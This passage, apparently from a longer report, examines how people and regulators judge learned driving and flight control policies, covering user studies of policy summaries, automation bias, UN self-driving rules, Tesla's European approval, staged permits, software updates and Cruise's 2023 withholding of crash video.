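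People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less and were much less willing to deploy it than those who saw the correct set. Leaving a critical state out of the set had no significant effect on either measure, though with only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect. People who saw the incomplete set later tended to take control from the policy more often, but this could easily have been chance.

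When the ball was close to the paddle, people who saw the correct set tended to take control less often than people who knew only the 95% win rate. Nearly half of those who saw the set still took control in a situation the policy could handle. From the win rate alone, people couldn't tell which 5% of cases the policy would lose, so they had little basis for deciding when to step in.

People's weak reaction to missing states is worrying because the set of critical states depends on the policy's own preferences or estimates, and so may leave out its most dangerous mistakes. If a driving policy hasn't learned that a pedestrian matters, it may estimate similar rewards for braking and continuing, in which case the scene won't qualify as critical. To catch the mistake, the viewer then has to notice that no pedestrians appear in the examples.

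In their main study, Huang and colleagues used two trained highway-driving policies. One crashed on average once every 700 time steps and the other once every 640, and the worse one also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Each of the 60 participants saw either ten critical states of each policy, about ten randomly chosen states, or a one-minute drive.

Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. But they were less likely than people in the other groups to take control from either policy. Critical states therefore helped people compare the two policies but also made them trust the worse one more.

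### Comparing an update with the version it replaces

Approvers often have to judge an updated policy whose earlier version has a track record, and that record is useful only if the update did no harm. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how well people can tell whether an update has done harm. Participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its mistakes. The system then switched to whichever of several similar policies best matched the corrections. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

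The analysis covers 280 people in four groups. A control group got only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where its members had just given corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the most contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, worse than chance. An agent can learn to avoid the mistake that someone has just corrected and still do worse elsewhere, and the familiar board mainly shows the improvement.

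The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. People also rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups. An approver who asked reviewers which demonstration was most helpful could therefore choose the wrong one.

A developer could run the old and new versions of a landing controller through the same thousands of simulated landings and show the approver those where the results differ most. The score used to compare the results needs to include the relevant hazards. A single contrasting example can mislead. If an update greatly improves landings in rare crosswinds but makes ordinary landings slightly worse, the most striking comparison will favour the update. The approver should see the largest differences in both directions, along with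 how often each kind of condition occurs.

### Heat maps of a policy's input

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. If the map highlights a pedestrian, an approver might conclude that the policy has learned to avoid pedestrians.

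Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain policies that play video games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, only three of which had further experimental support. They then tested three explanations by changing the game and checking whether the maps changed as each explanation predicted.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the policy has learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap sideways, the highlighted area did not reliably move with it.

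In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps highlighted the area around the displayed score. Changing the score made the policy play worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the maps stayed much the same. An approver who looked only at the maps would have missed the problem. Another proposed explanation was that the policy watches for nearby enemies, but the brightness around an enemy was almost unrelated to its distance from the player.

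Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. Their experiments tested the maps without human participants, so they don't measure how often the maps mislead people. An approver can test a driving policy the same way. If a map suggests that the policy reacts to pedestrians, testers can move the pedestrian, remove them or change their clothing in a simulator, and see whether the car's behaviour changes as it should.

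### Why a selection without errors is reassuring

Winning paths, critical states and demonstrations each show only a small selection of what the policy might do. People react strongly to an error they can see. When they see none, they tend to treat the policy as safe, even if the selection was unlikely to include an error.

The more likely an unsafe policy is to produce a set of examples with no failures, the less such a set should reassure an approver. Suppose a policy mishandles 5% of the situations that matter. Ten situations chosen at random would show no failures 60% of the time. If an approver was 90% sure the policy was safe, and the only alternative was a policy with this flaw, ten random examples without a failure should raise that confidence only to 94%. If the selection method could never reveal the flaw, the examples shouldn't raise the approver's confidence at all.

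People also have to guess what the policy does in situations they haven't seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, describe two ways of doing this. A person can work out the policy's apparent goal and predict what would serve it, or assume that the policy will do what it did in a similar situation. They asked 147 people to predict actions in a grid game and a simulated medical treatment, and found that people generalise differently in different contexts. Choosing examples to suit the way people generalise improved predictions in some cases.

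People can miss a fault whether they predict a policy's behavior from its apparent goal or from similar cases. A viewer who sees a car stop for three pedestrians may infer that it aims to avoid pedestrians, when it has only learned to stop at crosswalks. A viewer who relies on similarity may assume that the car will react to a person pushing a bicycle as it does to a pedestrian.

More active teaching doesn't reliably help people predict what a robot will do. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), one group explained their predictions of a robot's moves, and another group also corrected examples of wrong moves. Neither group predicted the robot's behaviour significantly better than a control group. The study had only 39 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

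### Relying on a tool's verdict

Approvers also use software that gives a verdict, such as a proof tool, a runtime monitor's log or a language model that reviews safety cases. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an approver skips the gusty landings because the review software did not flag them. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when an approver accepts a controller because the software wrongly recommended it.

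Requiring a person to confirm a system's decision isn't enough to prevent mistakes. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved the engagement. Kahn and colleagues partly blame training that relied on rote drills and encouraged operators to react quickly and trust the system.

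The British Post Office case is closer to an approver's situation because people had much longer to examine the evidence. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Those responsible trusted the software despite substantial evidence against it, preferring to believe that hundreds of people had committed theft or fraud.

Telling people to distrust the system can fail too. The US Navy trained its crews to put human judgement ahead of the similar AEGIS system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending.

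Kahn and colleagues' evidence comes from operators and users, so it doesn't show how often approvers make such errors. A sensible precaution is for reviewers to record their own verdict and reasons before they see the tool's. If the two verdicts differ, someone has to investigate rather than automatically accept either one.

### Improving an inspection

The clearest improvement in these experiments came from showing people where two versions of a policy differ most. Critical states also helped people tell two policies apart, and seeing wrong actions made them less willing to deploy a policy. An approver can ask to see the worst failures found by a simulator search, because people are much better at recognising a failure on a screen than at imagining one. For a written rule, the approver can ask for a run that obeys the rule and still ends badly. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which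 of several rules is valid, so that they can't just approve the one in front of them, but none of these studies tested this.

Most participants were members of the public, often from online panels, and few had experience approving machines. Professional approvers may do better because they have more time, training and colleagues to consult. But they also have to judge much more complicated policies, sometimes under pressure to approve them. Formal-methods experts in Siu and colleagues' study made confident errors, so expertise may not solve the problem.

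An organisation can measure how well its reviewers detect faults by planting known faults in some of the material they inspect. If the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 51%, by the exact bound used earlier for test runs. The planted faults should include hazards missing from the demonstrations as well as wrong actions, because a reviewer who is good at spotting a bad landing may not notice that every landing took place in calm air.

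## How regulators grant, limit and withdraw permission

Regulators decide on the same incomplete evidence as any other approver, but they can limit where a system operates, require reports from its maker and halt the system's operation. In Europe, authorities must approve a type of car before anyone may sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars.

### An application under the UN rules

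On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules on fully automated driving, with identical requirements under two treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the US, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

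The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving the parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which is unlikely because all the countries that voted in June supported it.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives in one city, in daylight, at up to 30 miles per hour. Based on the account of the draft text in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by a law firm, the company would have to:

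1. describe the operational design domain, including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic;
2. run a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and responding to crashes, and submit it to regular audits;
3. write a safety case arguing that the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk;
4. support the safety case with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and carry out further tests or demonstrations if the authority asks for them;
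5. monitor the cars after approval, report safety-related events to the authority and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

Each car must also record safety data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. A late proposal would make manufacturers document what each simulator is for and where it is unreliable. The proposal is listed in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

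The rules set no maximum crash rate. They also require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. No finite number of tests can prove that a system meets this requirement, so the authority must judge whether the safety case is convincing. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

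The applicant also has some choice over the standard of comparison. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a British proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine that level, which they could do by modelling a reference driver or comparing behaviour. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with very different evidence.

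In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements in the text still have no assessment instructions and that some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the paper). The forum's working party submitted a guidance document in November to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

Consistency matters because of mutual recognition. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive an approved car, and Britain replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A company can choose where to apply, so the least demanding authority could end up deciding for everyone. The 1958 agreement offers some protection, because a country that finds that approved vehicles don't meet the rules can report them to the authority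 that approved them and ban their sale until the problem is fixed.

The rules apply to both hand-written and learned driving software. In October, Japan proposed a separate review of systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its paper lists the difficulties of explaining such a model's decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

### Self-certification in the US and two routes in Britain

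In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its car meets federal safety standards, and no federal official has to approve the car before it is sold. Those standards cover things like brakes and airbags, and none tests how well a computer drives. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts once cars are on the road. It investigates crashes, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and makes companies report certain crashes. NHTSA is now seeking to renew that reporting duty for three years with fewer requirements.

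The US voted for the new UN rules, but the vote doesn't make them American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement decides through its own procedures whether to adopt them. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't adopt them. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. But for a deployment permit, the company itself has had to certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Many other states require much less.

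Britain opened a permit scheme for automated passenger services on 15 May 2026. It allows trials with or without a safety driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve didn't use the scheme when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. Transport for London licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a licensed driver in the driver's seat who is legally responsible for the whole journey. By then, no operator had completed the first stage of the new permit process in London.

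The older route is quicker because the licensing authority only had to accept a car with a responsible driver in it. It didn't have to decide whether Wayve's policy could drive safely alone, which is the hardest question. The London service may produce useful evidence for that later decision, but counts of its drivers' interventions will have the same weaknesses as the disengagement counts described earlier.

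### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's system, until recently called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), uses neural networks to steer, brake, accelerate and change lanes. A person has to supervise it and remains responsible, so the new UN rules don't apply. It comes under UN Regulation No. 171, an existing regulation on driver assistance, but does some things that regulation doesn't allow.

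Tesla therefore relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, an exemption for new technology that existing rules don't permit. One country can grant a provisional approval for its own roads, and other countries can choose to recognise it. Approval across the EU requires votes in favour from the representatives of at least 15 of the 27 member states, which together must have at least 65% of the EU's population.

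The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. RDW had assessed and tested the system for more than 18 months, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The approval drew on more than 1.6 million kilometres of driving on public roads, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*.

That is about a million miles. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below three per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in its cities at 3.77. A million miles provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The result also reflects both the policy and the person supervising it, and owners may be less attentive than test drivers.

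RDW argues that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. A driver without any such system might be safer still, and the argument also depends on the monitoring working. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works after videos showed the 43 drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often drivers fall asleep.

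In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system unless Tesla disabled a function called Speed Offset (trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026)). The function lets the driver set how far the car may exceed the speed limit it has detected (B.T.'s *Svensk myndighed er skeptisk over for Teslas førersystem* (2026)). More test driving couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the specification should allow speeding.

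Lithuania and Estonia recognised the Dutch approval before the EU vote, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. By 12 June four countries had followed the Netherlands, most recently Belgium, according to Karlsson (2026), *Belgien ger tummen upp till FSD (Supervised)*. Finland's regulator, Traficom, was still examining the system in mid-June and expected the EU vote in October.

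On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla. One change reduced the maximum speeding margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling 50% over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance it would need at the limit, and a car travelling 10% over needs 1.21 times. The change is a large improvement, but it doesn't fully meet the condition in Sweden's letter because the car can still speed.

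As of early December, the member states haven't voted. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says they may vote on 15 December, and that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. If they refuse, the provisional approval ends six months later. If they agree, the European Commission has to start changing the general rules to accommodate the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a decision about one company's product, made in meetings closed to outsiders, would set policy for all such systems.

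### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or share a task with one, but not more independent automation. Developers have to freeze the model before approval. EASA left reinforcement learning for later, and expected to restrict the use of learned components at the two highest software assurance levels, A and B. In November 2025 it proposed turning this approach into formal specifications.

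ED-324, the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard described earlier, has similar limits and is still a draft.

A network that reads runway signs or recommends an altitude to a pilot could fit within these limits. Jiang and Yang's landing controller falls outside them because it was trained with reinforcement learning and lands the aircraft without a pilot. A developer could still ask an aviation authority for special conditions for a single project, but they would have to agree on what evidence is sufficient.

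This caution may delay some systems that would have saved lives. It is still easier to defend in aviation than on the roads, because airliners are already so safe that a learned controller could make them only slightly safer but much more dangerous.

### Expanding in stages

A staged permit lets a regulator approve a small operation first, such as ten cars with safety drivers, and expand it as evidence accumulates. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposes separate approvals for the vehicle and for its deployment in a particular place, followed by monitoring. A robotaxi could then be approved as a vehicle but not permitted to drive in a city with trams.

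Granting permission in stages reduces the harm from a false approval, but evidence accumulates more slowly. As calculated earlier, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that the cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 400 days to cover that distance. Two hundred cars would need 40 days, but if the policy were dangerous, they would also injure people ten times as fast.

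Regulators can get earlier warnings from near misses. In October the European Commission presented a UN working group with research on measures that might predict crashes, based on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would identify the crash 88% of the time. But a measure that works for human drivers may miss the failures of a learned policy, which might keep a safe distance from every vehicle but fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

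Granting permission in stages works only if the regulator is willing to move a company back a stage. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet. When an expansion depends on a good record, the regulator should set a written limit that triggers a cut. Otherwise, people will argue after each incident about whether it was serious enough to justify a reduction.

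### When the software changes

An approval applies to the version the regulator assessed, but developers of learned policies may want to release a new version every few weeks. Full re-approval of each version is the safest response, but also the slowest. If it takes six months, people will spend that time exposed to faults the developer already knows how to fix.

The usual alternative is change-impact analysis, in which engineers work out which functions an update affects and retest only those. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must assess whether a software update affects anything covered by an approval, and apply to extend the approval if it does. Change-impact analysis works well for a change like Tesla's new speeding margin, which lowers one limit. But retraining a neural network can change nearly all of its weights, so a developer who adds examples of gusty landings can't assume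 that landings in calm air will stay the same.

A third option is to agree on the changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could use scans from more hospitals to retrain a program that detects strokes, provided the new version passes the agreed tests, but it couldn't use the plan to make the program detect tumours as well.

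A plan for the landing controller might allow retraining on more wind data, but not night landings or a second runway. The developer would test each new version on landings not used in training, and keep the old version ready in case the update causes problems.

Even a careful plan can let safety decline gradually. Suppose the plan allows each update to be up to 5% more dangerous than the version before it, because small differences are hard to detect. Ten such updates could make the policy 63% more dangerous without breaking the rule. The tests should therefore compare every update with the version that the regulator originally approved. Each update also gives an unsafe version another chance to pass by luck, as when a developer tests many versions at once.

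In an October presentation to a UN group, the Netherlands proposed going further for cars. It suggested regulating AI by auditing how a company manages data, development, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need re-approval. Such audits would probably catch careless companies, but they are weak evidence about any particular version. A sound process can still produce a bad version, and Jiang and Yang's results show that a newer version can do worse than an older one.

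### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit the pedestrian too, and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as programmed, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

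Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. By then, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff had decided to play the full video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably stopped the officials from seeing it clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV, however, said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

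On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit as well. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

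One crash says little about a fleet's crash rate, and engineers could correct the response that caused the dragging. The loss of trust was harder to repair because it affected all the other evidence. If a company reports only a fraction r of its serious crashes, the rule of three becomes

upper bound = 3 / (r × miles driven)

A million miles without a reported crash gives an upper bound of three crashes per million miles if the company reports every crash, and six if it reports half of them. A regulator who no longer knows what share of crashes the company reports can't calculate a bound.

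The case also shows why a regulator needs the power to act quickly. The DMV could suspend the permits on the day it decided to. Concealing a video isn't a defect in the car, so a regulator that relied only on recalls would have had to identify a defect before it could act.

### Who should produce the evidence

Regulators depend on applicants for evidence, even when applicants hide nothing. The applicant chooses which simulator to build, which roads to drive on and which results to put in the safety case. HORIBA MIRA proposes that the regulator receive a safety case report instead of the full safety case, which may be too large to examine. This is practical, but it lets the applicant decide what is important enough to include.

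The public usually sees even less. Popa reports that the Dutch approval of Tesla's system rests on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that correct use of the system improves road safety. According to an ETSC statement, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW may have relied on its own tests instead, but outsiders can't check this without the file.

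The FAA, the US aviation regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

These cases are the main argument for independent testing. A tester who doesn't profit from approval has less reason to overlook a failure, and can keep the tests secret so that developers can't train for them. Independent investigators are also useful after a crash. ETSC wants them to publish what they find so that other manufacturers and regulators can learn from it.

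Developers can reply that outsiders can't do most of the work. Only the developer can run its simulator millions of times, and its engineers know best where the policy is weak. Standard official tests could be worse than a safety case because companies would optimise for them, as researchers have found with driving benchmarks. If a government laboratory designed all the tests, a manufacturer might claim that passing them was all it had to do. I find the first two points persuasive reasons not to replace developers' evidence, but they don't justify accepting it unchecked.

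A regulator can let the developer produce most of the evidence and concentrate on checking its accuracy. For instance, it could choose 29 situations at random from the operational design domain, have the developer predict the result of each, and run them on a track. If the developer's predictions are wrong in 10% of situations, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 29 predictions will be wrong. Twenty-nine tests can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million, but they can reveal that the method used to estimate that rate is unreliable.

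Inspectors can also check records by random sampling. If a company has misreported 2% of its test runs, an inspector who compares 150 randomly chosen runs with the raw data has a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported run. The inspector has to choose the runs from a complete list, which the company may control. The data recorders required by the UN rules could help if regulators read some of them directly instead of waiting for the company's summary.

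Penalties for withholding information also matter, because random checks will miss a single hidden video. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a criminal offence for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to give false safety information or leave out important facts. Under such a law, a company that stayed silent while a video failed to load would face serious legal risk.
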